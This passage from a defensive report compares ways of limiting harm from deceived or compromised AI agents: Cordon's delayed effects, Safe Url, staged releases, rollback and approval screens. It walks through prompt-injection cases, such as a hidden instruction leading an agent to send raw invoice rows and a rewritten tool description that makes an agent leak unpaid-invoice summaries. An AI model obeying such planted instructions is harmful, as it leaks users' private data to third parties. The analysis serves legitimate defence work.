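*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) delays the effects of a task until software can check them all together. File changes go into a separate copy, while messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox. Cordon also records which earlier results each action depends on, so it can connect the chat message to the logs. After the check, it either applies the changes and releases the actions, or discards them all.

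The researchers built 45 workflows that each led to a harmful action. An unprotected agent carried out all 45 actions. Stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14 in time, detected 5 too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. But the researchers built the stand-ins themselves and designed the workflows around the risks that Cordon checks for, so the result is weak evidence that Cordon would stop attacks they didn't anticipate.

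Cordon barely affected ordinary work. On one benchmark, the agent completed 90.0% of tasks with it and 87.5% without, and on another it completed every task either way. In the risky workflows, average time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when a user approved every request. Delaying actions can also block some tasks. For example, if an agent needs the booking number from one purchase to make the next, it can't continue while the first purchase is waiting in the outbox.

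Once Cordon releases a payment, the handler determines what happens to it. Chen and colleagues therefore say that Cordon may not contain services that change over time or tools with effects it can't observe.

OpenAI designed a narrower safeguard for ChatGPT, called Safe Url, to detect when the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and prompts the agent to try another way. Safe Url covers page visits and bookmarks in OpenAI's Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in its Deep Research feature.

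This approach suits attacks like the restructuring e-mail because Safe Url only needs to detect whether private information is leaving, not whether the e-mail is honest. OpenAI's description gives no detection or false-alarm rate, so Safe Url is hard to compare with CaMeL or Progent. It also can't track information that an approved supplier receives and then passes on.

### Releasing software in stages

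A staged release limits the damage a deployment agent can do, just as the daily spending cap limits how much an agent can spend. Suppose a company has 100,000 customers and sends each new version to 1% of them for a day, then to 10%, then to everyone. If a deceived agent releases a harmful version and someone notices on the first day, at most 1,000 customers receive it. If nobody notices until the second stage, up to 10,000 customers receive it.

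As with payments, the deployment tool shouldn't enforce its own limit, because a changed tool with a key for publishing to everyone can skip the rollout stages. The limit holds if the distribution service enforces the stages and the tool's key works only for the first one. An attacker can still tamper with the software later in the process. In the Claude Code extension attack, the attacker replaced the copy in the delivery cache, so earlier stages would have made no difference.

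A staged release helps only if the harm shows early. A thousand customers may not complain about a program that has become slightly slower, and malicious code could stay inactive until a date when everyone has installed it.

Rollback limits how long the harm lasts, but often restores less than people expect. Chen and colleagues made an agent take a bad step, undid it in several ways and checked whether the task could continue. After a standard Git restore or reset, a median of 73 differences remained in the files, and the task could not continue in any of the 15 trials. It could continue in 12 trials when a clean-up command was added, and in all 15 with Cordon's rollback. These tests covered only files on one computer. Rollback cannot retrieve a stolen key, and restoring an older release may bring back an old flaw, as happened when GitHub's 1.3 handler made repositories public.

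### What a person needs to see before approving

An operator can also require a person to confirm the most serious actions. How well this works depends heavily on what the person sees.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

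In the study, 80 volunteers approved or rejected agents' requests, half of which were harmful. Each volunteer made 12 decisions using one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
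| The arguments, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

MCP recommends showing users a tool call's arguments, but people in one study who saw them still approved 43% of the harmful requests. The best screen added a sentence explaining that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, with a link to the evidence. Its adjusted advantage over the full log was 7.9 percentage points, but this is uncertain because the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. People probably look less carefully in ordinary work, where harmful requests are much rarer than in the study.

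A consequence statement can only include what the monitoring software has found. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor caught 89.2% of 120 violations. When it blocked actions, the rate of harmful effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. It therefore seems sensible for software to refuse clear violations and leave people only the cases that need judgement.

Approval fatigue is another reason to ask people less often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that flaws in user review contributed to 105. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated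 approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. A client that treats them as a lasting preference could give an agent more freedom than the user wants. The study suggests showing whether an action is reversible and asking for extra confirmation when it isn't.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computing jobs, with an approval mode in which an agent needs the user's permission only for certain actions. The agent can read logs and edit the user's project folders freely. It must ask before writing elsewhere in the home directory, partly because such a change could alter the agent's own permissions. It must also ask before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands. Alternatively, the user can approve a whole plan at once, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists among existing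 designs. This avoids many prompts, but the user approves the plan before the agent has read whatever might deceive it.

For a payment, a useful confirmation screen would show the payee's registered name, whether the company has paid that account before, where the agent found the account number and whether the bank can reverse the transfer. The client can't show what a changed handler will do, but if the bank asks for confirmation instead, the user sees the payee and amount that the bank received.

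Records of an agent's actions help people investigate problems they missed at the time. Only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) logged or audited their agents' actions. The rest would find it hard to tell whether the agent or the tool caused a bad payment.

### Which defence helps in which case

Pinning can catch a changed description, and probe calls can sometimes catch changed behaviour, but neither limits the loss from a change it misses. The defences in this table can limit that loss in at least some cases.

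| Defence | Someone deceives the agent | A tool's description changes | A tool's behaviour changes behind the same API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee list and caps at the bank | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss of money, but not of data |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Limit what the agent can reach | Limit what the agent can reach | Limit what the tool can reach, if another service enforces them |
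| CaMeL | Stops strangers from adding steps, but false data needs a policy | Little help, because the planner trusts descriptions | Stops the tool's replies from adding steps, but doesn't control its effects |
| Progent | Blocks calls outside the rules | Blocks calls outside the rules, unless the new text influences them | No control over the handler |
| AgentBound | Limits what local servers can do for the agent | Blocks forbidden files and addresses | Blocks forbidden files and addresses on local servers only |
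| Cordon | Can stop a harmful combination of steps | Can stop a harmful combination of steps | Can undo local changes it observes, but not a remote tool's effects |
| Safe Url | Can catch private data on its way to a third party | Can catch some leaks, but not data an approved supplier passes on | Can't see what the supplier does with data |
| Human confirmation | Helps if the screen shows the consequence | Helps if the screen shows the consequence | Helps if the service that acts asks for it |
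| Staged release | Limits how many customers the harm reaches | Limits how many customers the harm reaches | Works if the distributor enforces the stages |

Microsoft's June 2026 guidance is mainly about the middle column. In its example, a finance team's agent uses an outside server to check suppliers' bank details. An update to the tool's description adds an instruction to attach a summary of the last thirty unpaid invoices to each request, supposedly for fraud detection. The next time an analyst asks about a supplier, the agent includes the summary in its request and the server returns a normal answer.

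Microsoft recommends that companies approve each server's publisher, turn on only the tools an agent needs, and review a new tool description as carefully as a change to the agent's own instructions. It also advises scanning outgoing calls for sensitive data, requiring human approval for high-impact actions, and watching for unfamiliar internet addresses. These measures fit the example well. Microsoft sells many of the products it recommends for them, and doesn't report in its guidance how often the measures stop an attack.

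Microsoft places the attack under two headings in OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, tool misuse and supply-chain vulnerabilities. It helps to consider both, because a company that thought only about its supply chain might vet the server carefully and still leave the agent free to send it thirty invoices. But the supply-chain heading is broad enough to include both a rewritten description and a rewritten handler, which need different defences, as the table shows.

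Suppose the server in Microsoft's example kept the same description but began selling the bank details it receives for checking. The agent would still send only what the task requires, to an approved address, so Microsoft's controls might not detect the misuse. The company using the agent could still limit the damage by sending less, such as an account number without the supplier's name or the amount owed.
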